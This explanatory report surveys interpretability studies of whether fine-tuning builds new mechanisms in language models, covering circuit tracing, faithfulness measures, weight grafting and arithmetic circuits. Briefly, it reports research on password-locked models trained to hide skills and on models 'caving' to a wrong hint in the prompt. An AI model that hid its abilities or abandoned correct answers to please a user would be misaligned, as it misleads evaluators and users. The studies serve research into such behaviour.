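# When fine-tuning builds mechanisms that the pretrained model did not have

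## What a mechanism is and how to tell that fine-tuning made a new one

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text over a very large collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning trains this base model further on a narrower set of data so that it follows instructions, solves arithmetic problems or handles another language. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside trained neural networks, have compared many models before and after fine-tuning. Most report that fine-tuning strengthened, redirected or hid mechanisms that pretraining had already produced.

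Fine-tuned models multiply numbers that their base models get wrong, recall facts from after the end of pretraining, and answer questions about images. These results suggest that training built something new inside the models, but this is often hard to establish because a model can fail at a task and still contain most of what the task requires.

### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short strings of digits, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers: they consist of a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector at every token. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, write the rule as

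h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the running vector at one token after layer ℓ. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Since layers only add to it, the output of an early layer can affect any later one, however far up the stack. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

The term Attn(ℓ) is the sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It compares a "query" computed from the current token with a "key" computed from each earlier token, and the better the match, the more of that earlier token's content it moves. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at each token separately and stores many associations, such as which capital belongs to which country.

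In a much simplified model given the words "The capital of France is", one attention head carries "France" to the final token, and an MLP layer there turns "France" into "Paris". These two components and the connection between them form a circuit. More generally, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) treats a model as a graph. The nodes are components, usually attention heads and MLP layers, and the edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another through the residual stream. A circuit is a small part of that graph that is responsible for a given behaviour. The five models in the paper have between 234 and 1,188 components. A mechanism is a circuit together with what each of its parts computes.

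Researchers check a circuit by running it alone, with the rest of the model disabled, and measuring its faithfulness. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, use the formula

faithfulness = (1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / F(M)) × 100%

where F(M) is the score of the whole model and F(C) the score of the circuit. The comparison is with the model, right or wrong, and has nothing to do with the correct answer. That becomes important below.

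### How fine-tuning changes the weights

The weights are the numbers, arranged in matrices, that determine what every head and MLP layer computes. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example inputs with the desired outputs, and training adjusts the weits to make those outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, an automatic checker or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Reinforcement learning therefore works only if the model sometimes produces a good answer that can be rewarded. Further training on large amounts of raw text, for example to teach the model a new language, is called continual pretraining.

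Many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a variant of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of new ones. For a weight matrix W, it learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model runs with W + BA. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W has about 16.8 million weights, but if the shorter side of B and A is 16, LoRA trains only about 131,000. BA can then add at most 16 independent directions to W, which makes the change easier to inspect.

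Any weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one direction in the incoming vector and produces one direction in the outgoing vector, with a certain strength. The directions here are singular vectors, and the strengths are singular values. Fine-tuning can change the strengths of the old pieces, or it can add a strong piece unlike any in the base model. This new piece is called an intruder dimension.

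### Four things that can be new

Fine-tuning may give a model a new behaviour, give a component a new role, change the connections between components, or add a new direction to a weight matrix. People sometimes call each of these "a new mechanism", but any one of them can change without the other three, as the France circuit shows.

Suppose the base model ranks "Paris" second, just behind the word "a". Training doubles the strength of the association that the MLP layer already had, and "Paris" moves to first place. Only the behaviour is new. Now suppose instead that "Paris" came first from the start, and that training strengthens a faint direction in the attention head until the head produces "Paris" by itself and the MLP layer only amplifies it. The answer and the edge between the two components are the same as before, but their roles have changed. Or suppose that a second head had always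 carried "France" to the final token without affecting the output, and training makes the MLP layer depend on that head. The answer and each component's role stay the same, but one edge has been replaced. Lastly, training could add to the MLP layer a direction that responds only to some rare token, which would have no visible effect on this prompt.

Measurements usually address one of the four. Wang and colleagues measured wiring. They fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters on arithmetic that the base models did badly, and extracted circuits at successive points in training. In three tasks, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. This looks like old components connected in new ways, though a stable list of nodes is weak evidence that the nodes kept their roles, because a whole MLP layer is a coarse unit and nearly every task needs several of them. Li and Subramani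 found that MLP layers make up about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but as much as 41% of a circuit.

### Testing whether the base model lacked it

The obvious test for a new mechanism is to ask the base model to do the task. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish a model that exhibits a capability from one that possesses it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is reasonable if it does not supply the capability. For example, the prompt may ask for a professional translation but may not include a French–English dictionary. As they point out, this definition makes it difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because the right prompt may be hard to find.

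A pretrained model can fail a bare question even when it has machinery for the task, so the standard remedy is to put worked examples in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-J and Phi-2 could not do addition problems posed as bare questions. With four examples in the prompt, most of the models' errors were exact multiples of ten (93% for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2), which means the last digit was right. Their layers also showed internal number patterns much like those of a model fine-tuned to add.

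Format can mislead just as badly, by making it look as if fine-tuning created a behavior that the base model already had. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied "caving", where a model drops a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one. Base models caved often in plain text but rarely in chat format, where four of the six could barely answer correctly and so had few correct answers to drop. Assistant training seemed to add caving in four models when they were tested in chat format, but in plain text the increase disappeared or reversed for three of them.

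Even heavy sampling can fail to reveal facts that a model has stored. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, drew 1,000 answers per question from each of three models. For 9% of the questions, none of the sampled answers was right, yet a linear classifier trained on the models' internal vectors for other questions ranked the right answer above every wrong one. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them finish it. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. The first token can itself give a clue, as "New" does for a city, and they caution that a corrected answer does not by itself prove that the model had stored the fact. But they also found that models continued a correct opening more confidently than a wrong one of the same answer type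 and prior probability, which is harder to explain by guessing.

The classifier in the Gekhman experiment is a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity out of another model's internal vectors. For example, a researcher might train a probe to read the carried digit in an addition problem. If no probe can find the digit in the base model but one finds it easily after fine-tuning, the case for a new computation is stronger. But Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlation, so a probe can succeed on information that plays no part in the model's output. A linear probe can also miss a quantity that is present, because the quantity is at another token or in a form that a linear readout cannot recover.

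Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out what it uses to produce an answer. Ablation switches a component off. Activation patching runs the model on two prompts, for instance "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and copies one internal vector from the Italy run into the France run. If the answer becomes "Rome", that vector was carrying the country. If these tests find no component in the base model that does the job, the mechanism may still be there. One reason is that other components can take over when some are switched off, so a component that normally does the job looks dispensable. Sharkey and colleagues count this backup behavior among the known weaknesses of circuit searches.

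The opposite problem is that a search for circuits nearly always finds something, even in a model that does the task badly. Wang and colleagues extracted circuits from a base model that was failing its arithmetic tasks. The circuits reproduced the model's poor performance with more than 80% faithfulness on most of the tasks, and 77.5% on addition and subtraction. Finding the same components before and after training is also weak evidence of reuse. Li and Subramani compared six tasks, from addition to science questions, and found that switching off a task's own circuit hurt that task, on average, only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit. With another search method the gap was 5.4 points, and the sets of components that the two methods picked for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. A claim of reuse needs evidence that the shared components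 do the same thing in both models.

Weight grafting works on the parameters instead of the vectors. The formula in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) is

θ(γ) = γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre

where θ_ft are the fine-tuned weights, θ_pre the pretrained ones, and γ a mask of ones and zeros that selects, for each weight, which of the two to use. If grafting a small region into the base model produces the new behaviour, that region is sufficient. If grafting everything except that region fails to produce it, the region is necessary. Patching a vector discards whatever earlier layers had put into it, whereas a graft leaves the incoming vector alone and changes only the computation that follows, an advantage that Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, exploit by switching weights token by token.

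Grafting shows where fine-tuning changed the model, but the grafted weights may do little more than switch on a mechanism the base model already had. When Gupta and colleagues added a single direction to the internal vectors of the Llama-3.1-8B base model at one layer, it caved on 87% of the test items, compared with 78% for the fully fine-tuned model. A random direction had no such effect. They also copied the base model's query and output weights for the responsible heads into the fine-tuned model, which barely changed how often it caved. This suggests that fine-tuning had not built the behaviour into those weights. They caution that this evidence is limited, since the copied heads still receive their input from the surrounding fine-tuned layers.

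The remaining control is to train a network of the same design on the task from random weights. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.74% accuracy on unseen problems. The same network trained from scratch reached 94.44%, and its wrong answers were often off by one. It had none of the periodic number patterns (with periods such as 2, 5 and 10) that the fine-tuned model used to get the last digit exactly right. The gap shows that pretraining helped, but not that the base model already had a circuit for adding, because a good representation of numbers would also explain it. Success from scratch would not show that fine-tuning built a new mechanism either, because fine-tuning may still use a shortcut from pretraining even when the task can be learned without one.

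### Reuse, rewiring, construction

These tests support one of three conclusions. Reuse means that the base model already performs the computation and fine-tuning strengthened, redirected or hid it. This includes wrappers, which are small learned changes over a capability that stays intact. Rewiring means that the base model already had the components, with their roles, but fine-tuning connected them in a way that causal tests do not find there. Construction means that fine-tuning produced a computation that causal tests cannot find in the base model at all.

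A finding that fine-tuning built a new mechanism thus depends on which tests were run, and a better prompt can overturn it. The amount of training needed is a useful clue, mainly when it is small. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide skills unless the prompt contained a password, then fine-tuned them on prompts without it. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, so when a handful of examples is enough, reuse is the likelier explanation. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples even though the models had the skill all along, so a long training run does not prove construction.

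A new mechanism can also rely on parts of the model that came from pretraining. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small on addition from random weights and got 53.95% accuracy. When they changed only the token embeddings, using the pretrained ones and keeping them frozen, accuracy rose to 100% in all five repetitions. Every layer above the embeddings started from random weights, so training must have built the addition circuit, using the pretrained representation of numbers.

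## Comparison cases: fine-tuning that strengthens an existing circuit

The most direct evidence for reuse comes from tasks where researchers mapped a circuit in the base model and then looked for it in the fine-tuned one. Two such studies, from 2024 and 2025, are now dated because they used Llama-7B, released in 2023, and GPT-2-small, released in 2019. A study from October 2026 tests the same idea on newer models and through several stages of training.

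### Tracking what is in which box

Entity tracking means keeping track of what a text says about each thing in it. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested it with prompts that list the contents of seven boxes, such as "The key is in Box D, the apple is in Box G", and end with "Box G contains the". The next word should be "apple", and a random guess among the seven objects is right 14% of the time. The object comes before the box in the list but after it in the final sentence, so a model cannot solve the task by finding where the final words appeared earlier and copying what came next.

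"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms: A Case Study on Entity Tracking" compares Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations shared by users, Goat-7B on synthetic arithmetic problems with LoRA, and FLoat-7B on Goat's data without LoRA. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy at tracking which box holds which object from 66% to 82%, while fine-tuning on conversations made almost no difference.

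| Model | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy of Llama-7B's circuit run alone in this model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (base) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Faithfulness here is simply the circuit's accuracy divided by the whole model's.

To find the circuit, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces the signal along a single route between two components. They ran Llama-7B on a normal prompt and on one with different boxes and objects, then substituted the second run's signal into the first along one route at a time. They kept the routes where this most reduced the probability of the right object. Working backwards from the output, they collected 90 attention heads, then dropped those that contributed less than 1%, which left 72.

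The 72 heads form four groups that work in sequence. Five heads at the list's mention of the box in question gather information about that part of the list. Twenty heads at the box's letter in the question identify the object's position in the list. Seven heads carry that position to the final token, where forty heads use it to find the object and copy it to the output.

The groups thus mainly pass on a position. Prakash and colleagues showed this by swapping signals between prompts. Suppose the answer to one prompt is the first object in its list, and the researcher copies in the position heads' outputs from another prompt, whose answer is the third object in its list. The model then tends to name the third object in the first prompt's list. If the heads carried a word, it would name the object from the other prompt instead. The groups had the same roles in all four models, except that the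 role of the five earliest heads remained unclear.

The base model's circuit scored 73% inside Goat, compared with 66% for the whole of Llama-7B and 82% for the whole of Goat. So they repeated the search in Goat and found a circuit of 175 heads, which contains 54 of the original 72. The larger size is partly a result of their choices, because path patching ranks heads without giving a cutoff, and they began with the top 200 heads in Goat but the top 90 in Llama-7B. Running Goat's circuit inside Llama-7B, with Llama-7B's own weights, was a better test of whether the extra heads were new. It scored 77%, 11 points above the whole model and 5 points below Goat. Most of the gain could therefore be achieved in the base model by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average. They guess that some of those heads push the model away from the right answer.

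To locate the improvement, they introduced cross-model activation patching, which runs two models on the same prompt and copies a component's output from one into the other. Llama-7B reached the fine-tuned models' accuracy when it received the outputs of the final group of heads from Goat or FLoat. It also improved substantially when it received only the outputs of the heads that carry the position. They conclude that arithmetic training gave the models better positional information and made the final group better at using it.

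The result for the final group of heads is weaker evidence than the result for the position-carrying heads, because the final group's output already contains whatever the earlier steps achieved. Llama-7B could use a position that Goat had encoded, so fine-tuning must have kept roughly the same encoding. There would be no particular reason to expect a mechanism built from scratch to use it.

### Choosing the right name

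In indirect object identification, a model completes a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Ann gave a book to". The answer is "Tom", the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had mapped the circuit for this task in GPT-2-small. Some heads detect that "Ann" occurs twice, and inhibition heads use this to steer the name mover heads away from "Ann", so that they copy "Tom" to the output. Negative name movers lower the score of "Tom", and backup name movers take over when the main ones are off.

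Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2-small on 6,360 such sentences for between 1 and 100 passes through the data. The gap between the model's raw scores for the right name and the repeated one grew from 3.55 in the base model to 11.56 after three passes and 26.83 after a hundred. At each stage they extracted a new circuit, which reproduced at least 98% of the whole model's gap.

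The gain had three sources. Existing heads performed their roles more strongly, and one name mover, for example, attended much less to the repeated name. Some heads from outside the circuit took on roles that other heads already had. And some backup name movers became regular ones, with one head's contribution to the gap rising from 0.4 to 1.8. The heads that joined the circuit contributed little relative to their number, about 2.2 points of the gap after three passes and only 0.4 after a hundred. Oddly, the negative name movers also grew stronger, although they work against the right answer.

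The backup heads do change role, but they already filled the new role whenever the main name movers were off. This is why Chhabra and colleagues call the process amplification. They found milder amplification in GPT-2 models trained on other material. The gap was 5.39 after instruction tuning and 4.5 after training on mathematical papers, but it stayed at 3.46 after training on Wikipedia text.

They then trained the model on wrong answers. In one dataset the last name was random, so Ann might give the book to "Stephanie". After three passes the inhibition heads suppressed both names in the sentence, the name movers stopped copying, and the right name scored barely above several unrelated ones. In another dataset the answer was the repeated name, "Ann". The gap fell to −11.06 after five passes because the name movers now copied "Ann", while the negative name movers switched to suppressing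 it. Most of the damage was inside the original circuit, although at least one head outside it also began to copy the repeated name. This is a case of redirection, because the training turned existing heads to the opposite purpose.

When Chhabra and colleagues retrained the damaged models on correct sentences, the original circuit came back within a few passes over the data and was stronger than in the base model. The circuits extracted from the two recovered models had faithfulness of 95% and 96%. They call this recovery neuroplasticity. It is consistent with the training on wrong answers having left most of the original circuit in place. But the same correct sentences also strengthen the circuit in an undamaged model, so the recovery does not show how much of the circuit had survived. Retraining a model that never had the circuit, as a control, would help separate the effect of what survived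 from the effect of the retraining itself.

A second task gave the same pattern. GPT-2-small completes "The war lasted from the year 1713 to the year 17" with later years, and one MLP layer produces much of this preference by raising the scores of all later years. Fine-tuning on correct examples strengthened this effect. Fine-tuning on reversed examples made the layer favour earlier years, and retraining on correct examples restored the original effect.

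### Following a hint in the prompt

In their October 2026 study, Gupta and colleagues examined caving to a wrong hint in models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Besides running the tests of prompt format and copied weights described earlier, they asked whether different kinds of hint use the same heads and which stage of training changes the effect.

The experiments used four kinds of hint: a user's guess ("I think the answer is B"), a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a worked example with a wrong label. Attention heads were ranked by how many lost answers came back when a head's output was reset to its value on the prompt without the hint. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, resetting the top eight heads together restored 69% to 92% of the lost answers, against at most 8% for random sets of eight. In Qwen-2.5-14B the top eight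 restored only 44%, so the effect was more spread out. In two models, heads chosen using three kinds of hint and tested on the fourth still restored 60% to 98% of the lost answers, which suggests that the different hints share one mechanism.

The heads are of two types. Readers attend mostly to the letter of the hinted option, while writers have a large effect on the answer but attend mostly elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues use the reader label only as a description, since a head may attend to a letter just because the model is about to choose it.

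Very little training is enough to make a base model cave to hints in chat format. After 50 training steps on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, the Llama-3.1-8B base model followed the hint on 86% to 94% of a fixed set of test items. Another model, fine-tuned from the same base on 939,000 examples, followed it 80% of the time. Resetting the eight attention heads identified in Meta's instruction-tuned Llama undid 54% to 73% of the new caving.

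Even that much training was unnecessary. With eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question, the base model followed the hint 69% of the time, up from 22%. Six of the reader and writer heads accounted for about half of the answers it now abandoned, with nearly all of that effect coming from the writers. No weights had changed, so these heads could already play this role in the base model. This is stronger evidence of reuse than finding the same heads before and after training.

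Gupta and colleagues then compared successive checkpoints (copies saved during training) of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2. These open model families go through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (training on pairs of a better and a worse answer), and finally reinforcement learning. The hint's effect on the probability of the wrong option grew during reinforcement learning in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of these increases were statistically significant.

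To find out why, they swapped attention patterns, which record how much each token takes from each earlier one, between the checkpoints from before and after that stage. They ran each checkpoint with the other's patterns in six middle layers and computed everything else with its own weights. When the hint was a user's guess, the swap moved the effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level in Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. In the final set of controls, swapping patterns in random groups of layers moved it less than 30% of the way.

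Those controls were a second attempt. In Tulu, some of the earlier random groups of layers had moved the effect almost as far as the chosen layers did, because they included the layer with the main writer head. This broke one of 13 rules that Gupta and colleagues set in advance and list as not met. The heads also mattered much less when models wrote free answers to open questions. Resetting them restored 16% of the lost answers in Gemma-2-2b and 7% in Llama-3.1-8B, where resetting random heads restored nearly as much. The evidence for a shared circuit is therefore fairly strong for multiple-choice questions but weak beyond them.

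Unlike the earlier studies, the 2026 study shows when the change happens during modern training, including reinforcement learning, and that the recipe matters even when the base model is the same. For example, Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B was considerably less affected by hints than Tulu's. Both recipes seem to set the strength of the same existing mechanism. Gupta and colleagues claim only that the later training did not build the circuit they identified, and they allow that it may have changed other parts of the model.

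### Tasks the base model could already do

In each of these cases, the base model already showed the behaviour to some degree. Llama-7B found the right object two times in three, nearly five times the rate of guessing. GPT-2-small already preferred the right name and the later year, and the base models in the hint study readily followed hints in plain text. In two of the three studies, the training data also had nothing to do with the behaviour. Goat was trained on arithmetic rather than on tracking boxes, and the 200 assistant examples contained no hints. Such training does little to favour a new mechanism for tracking boxes or following hints, even if the model could form one.

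Wang and colleagues objected in 2025 that earlier circuit studies often chose tasks that pretrained models already did well, where fine-tuning mainly enhances existing mechanisms, for instance by adding a few attention heads. The conclusion may not carry over to the more practical case of a model that starts out weak in a domain and is trained on data from it.

Path patching, as Prakash and colleagues used it, identifies routes whose disruption lowers the probability of the right answer, so it works best on tasks the base model can already do to some extent. If the base model gives the right answer almost no probability, disrupting a route can barely lower it. They also searched only for attention heads and kept every MLP layer in the circuit. That suits the box task, which mostly involves moving information between tokens. But a new computation inside an MLP layer, such as a step of multiplication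 or a newly stored fact, would not have shown up as a new part of the circuit.

The untested case is a base model that fails a task even with worked examples in the prompt and is then trained on that task directly and at length. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one task and three fine-tuned models, and that only further tasks and models can show whether the pattern is typical. But they also suggest that a fine-tuned model's mechanism indicates how its base model would do the same task, and that this is especially useful where the base model struggles. In their ethics statement, they argue that responsibly developed base models would greatly reduce the risk of fine-tuning introducing dangerous behaviours. Both suggestions assume that fine-tuning still strengthens existing mechanisms when the base model has little to strengthen. The study could not test this assumption,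 because its base model was already right two times in three.

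## Short arithmetic that the base model gets wrong

Wang and colleagues partly tested that case with five kinds of arithmetic task, mostly in Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 24 layers. The tasks are addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, continuing a number sequence (26, 66, 106, 146, ...), finding a least common multiple, and giving the next value of a linear function such as y = 5x + 201. Each set has 2,000 to 5,000 problems. They trained on four fifths of each set and used the rest to measure accuracy and find circuits.

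The table shows accuracy in per cent, with LoRA at two ranks. The rank is the number of directions that LoRA can add to a weight matrix.

| Task | Base model | LoRA, rank 2 | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add/subtract within 100 | 46.9 | 94.4 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| Add/subtract within 300 | 18.3 | 72.6 | 80.5 | 79.2 |
| Add/subtract within 500 | 9.9 | 55.6 | 69.7 | 63.6 |
| Multiply/divide | 39.8 | 90.0 | 96.3 | 95.8 |
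| Number sequences | 15.7 | 67.1 | 92.7 | 91.5 |
| Least common multiple | 18.8 | 86.4 | 92.8 | 91.4 |
| Linear functions | 32.0 | 84.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 |

The base scores are low, but far above guessing. Before fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B solved nearly half of the problems within 100. On multiplication and division, it reached 90% accuracy after two passes over 1,600 training problems with rank-2 LoRA, which trains about 0.1% as many weights as full fine-tuning. So small a change is unlikely to have built a multiplication procedure from nothing. Number sequences needed a larger change, since accuracy rose from 67% at rank 2 to 93% at rank 32.

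Part of the gain may not come from better arithmetic. The multiplication prompt asks for only the final answer and gives no worked example, and Wang and colleagues do not report how the base model does with worked examples. The linear-function prompt lists the earlier values (206, 211, 216), so a model can find the next one by adding 5, without evaluating the function.

### How edge attribution patching scores an edge

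Researchers can test directly whether an edge matters by patching it and measuring how much the output changes. This takes a separate run of the model for every edge on every prompt, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts 80,581 edges in Pythia-1.4B. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one that differs in some detail, then uses a backward pass to compute the gradient for each edge, which is how sharply the model's error would respond to a small change in that edge's signal.

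Wang and colleagues used a refined version, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It scores an edge E as

score(E) ≈ | (e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ · (1/m) Σₖ ∇L(eₖ) |

where e_clean and e_corr are the vectors that the edge carries on the two prompts, L is the loss (a number for how far off the output is), and the sum runs over m = 5 points on the way from one signal to the other. In words, the score is the change in the signal multiplied by the average sensitivity of the loss to that signal. If an edge carried a single number, 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the average gradient were 0.1, the score would be 0.3. The averaging matters because the loss can be flat at the clean prompt and steep a little further on.

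The formula gives a score of zero to any signal that is the same in both prompts. In the addition and subtraction task, the corrupted prompt swaps the operation, for example "7 − 12" in place of "7 + 12". A language model's computation at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so everything it computes at the "7" is identical in the two runs. The scores therefore favour edges that carry the choice between adding and subtracting, and a change in how the model adds the digits could go largely undetected. This is less of a problem for the sequence, common multiple and function tasks, where the corrupted prompt changes the numbers.

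There is no standard cut-off for how many of the scored edges to keep in a circuit. Earlier work reached 85% faithfulness with the top 1–2% of edges on simpler tasks. Wang and colleagues kept the top 5%, a share chosen so that faithfulness stayed above 70%. By Makou's count, that would be about 4,000 edges. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) ran the same method with three cut-offs: the top 2.5%, the top 5%, and the smallest set with faithfulness above 0.85. When the share is fixed, every edge that enters the circuit pushes another out, so if training merely strengthened some edges, others would drop out even if they worked exactly as before.

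### Similar nodes and different edges

Wang and colleagues extracted a circuit from the base model and from ten checkpoints during fine-tuning. Their rate of change is

Δ = (1/n) Σₜ (changes from checkpoint t to t+1) / S₀ × 100%

where S₀ is the number of nodes, or of edges, in the base model's circuit. This is the measure by which edges changed two to three times as fast as nodes. The added and deleted edges are mostly in the middle layers and the added nodes in the middle and later ones, while the early layers hardly change. Outside addition and subtraction, the circuits lean more on the later layers.

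The result does not depend on LoRA, since full fine-tuning altered the circuits in much the same way, as did AdaLoRA and IA3, two other methods that train few weights. IA3 changed them least, which Wang and colleagues attribute to it training the fewest weights. They also fine-tuned GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B on addition and subtraction. Edges again changed faster than nodes, and OPT-6.7B, the largest model, had the highest rates of change.

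They conclude from this that new circuits emerge after fine-tuning, mainly through new connections among existing components. That would be rewiring in this report's terms, and two further experiments give the conclusion some support.

One of them used the edge changes to improve training, by giving a higher LoRA rank to the five layers whose edges had changed most. On addition and subtraction within 300, this reached 82.7%, against 77.5% with five random layers and 78.4% for ordinary LoRA with slightly more trainable weights. The gap between the chosen and random layers was over ten points on number sequences but half a point on multiplication and division. The edge changes seem to mark layers where extra capacity helps. The comparison is not entirely clean, because in most tasks the chosen layers also had a higher learning rate, and the listed settings do not include a learning rate for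 the random layers.

The other experiment used two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. The base model solved only 0.9% of them, so of the tasks in the study, this one comes closest to a skill the model lacked. Fine-tuning with LoRA at rank 32 raised accuracy to 64.7%. Wang and colleagues merged the circuits for the two separate steps and compared the result with the circuit for the whole problem. These two circuits shared 470 of their 1,000 highest-scoring edges, somewhat more than the 357 shared by the circuits for addition and multiplication.

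### Whether the circuits are new

Wang and colleagues treat the high faithfulness of the base model's circuits as support for the circuits they discovered. But if the base model answers 37 + 48 with 75, a circuit that also gives 75 is perfectly faithful. The base model's circuit could therefore score high whether it is a working procedure that is too weak, a faulty procedure, or the route by which the model makes a plausible guess.

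Faithfulness also depends on what happens outside the circuit during the test. In the usual procedure, the other edges still carry signals from the corrupted prompt, and on "7 − 12" those signals include both numbers. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports an EAP-IG circuit in Llama-3.2-1B for choosing the right name in a sentence. The circuit scored 1.00 under patching but 0.35 when everything outside it was set to zero. It contained 371 of the model's 528 components.

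Nodes change more slowly than edges partly because of how changes are counted. A component leaves the circuit only when its last edge does. Pythia-1.4B has 384 attention heads and 24 MLP layers, so 4,000 edges would give each of them about twenty on average. Many edges could cross the cut-off in either direction while the list of nodes stayed almost the same. The formula also adds up the changes at every step, so an edge that drops out at one checkpoint and returns at the next counts twice, even though it is back in the circuit.

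Researchers have only recently measured how much edges change by chance. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They redrew the prompts 100 times and repeated the search in GPT-2-small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits from the same model overlapped by 0.56 on average, where 1 means identical sets of edges. Changing the settings could reduce the overlap much further, and one combination in the instruction-tuned Llama gave an overlap of 0.086 with the typical circuit. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. However, the circuits had at most 33 edges in the Llama model for which they list sizes, and larger ones might be more stable.

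Makou and colleagues found that large circuits can be unstable too. They tested Pythia models on continuing a random sequence of words when it repeats. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits extracted from the same weights, using different words of similar frequency, had an overlap of only 0.385. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 56% of their edges, so nearly half would look "new" without any training. Their search method, ACDC, removes edges one at a time, and the task is not arithmetic, so the figure does not carry over directly to Wang's study. But EAP-IG did worse in their tests. In models above 160 million parameters, its circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%.

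Circuits with different edges still did much the same computation. Makou and colleagues took edges that appeared only in circuits for words of one frequency and added them to the edges common to all the circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges helped with words of other frequencies 97% as much as with words of the original frequency. They also trained small models on a task with two rules, which ablation showed to depend on different components, and the same tests detected that difference. The lack of a detected difference in the copying task is therefore evidence that the circuits share a computation.

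Part of the instability comes from the scoring formula. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) point out in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that EAP-IG weights the gradients at all intermediate points equally, even where the signal hardly moves. They instead weight each gradient by how far the signal moves at that step, and in their tests the resulting circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's and often more stable. Another part comes from the prompts. When the paper's experiments varied the sentence template in a grammar task, GPT-2-small's circuits fell into two groups that shared almost no edges.

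Arithmetic circuits are similarly unstable. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) split arithmetic into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand. No two subtasks had identical circuits, though some components seemed to matter in all of them. A single circuit for all sums within 500 therefore averages over several kinds of problem. This instability may be avoidable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports overlaps above 0.95 between repeated runs of a search with built-in stability checks, but in image classifiers.

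Wang and colleagues checked the stability of their circuits by altering between 10% and 90% of the problems, for instance changing 7 + 12 to 7 + 15, and extracting the circuit again. The edges changed much less in the base and fine-tuned models than in a network with random weights, which is good evidence that the circuits reflect something the models learned. A test for new circuits would instead compare the change during fine-tuning with the change between two extractions from a single checkpoint on fresh problems.

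The change is also unlikely to be all noise, because fewer edges changed from one checkpoint to the next as accuracy levelled off. But a model's wiring can shift during training without the model gaining any new ability. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) followed Pythia-1B through pretraining and found that, after the model had learned to match verbs to their subjects, the information moved from a head in layer 15 to one in layer 13. To show that the new edges do the arithmetic, researchers would have to disable them in the fine-tuned model, or run the new circuit with the base model's weights, as Prakash and colleagues did for entity tracking.

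### How periodic features give the last digit

Edge lists don't show what the components compute. Zhou and colleagues studied this for addition in GPT-2-XL, which did better when it was pretrained and then fine-tuned than when it was trained from scratch. GPT-2-XL has a single token for every number up to 520, so they kept both numbers at 260 or below, and the model has to give its whole answer as one token.

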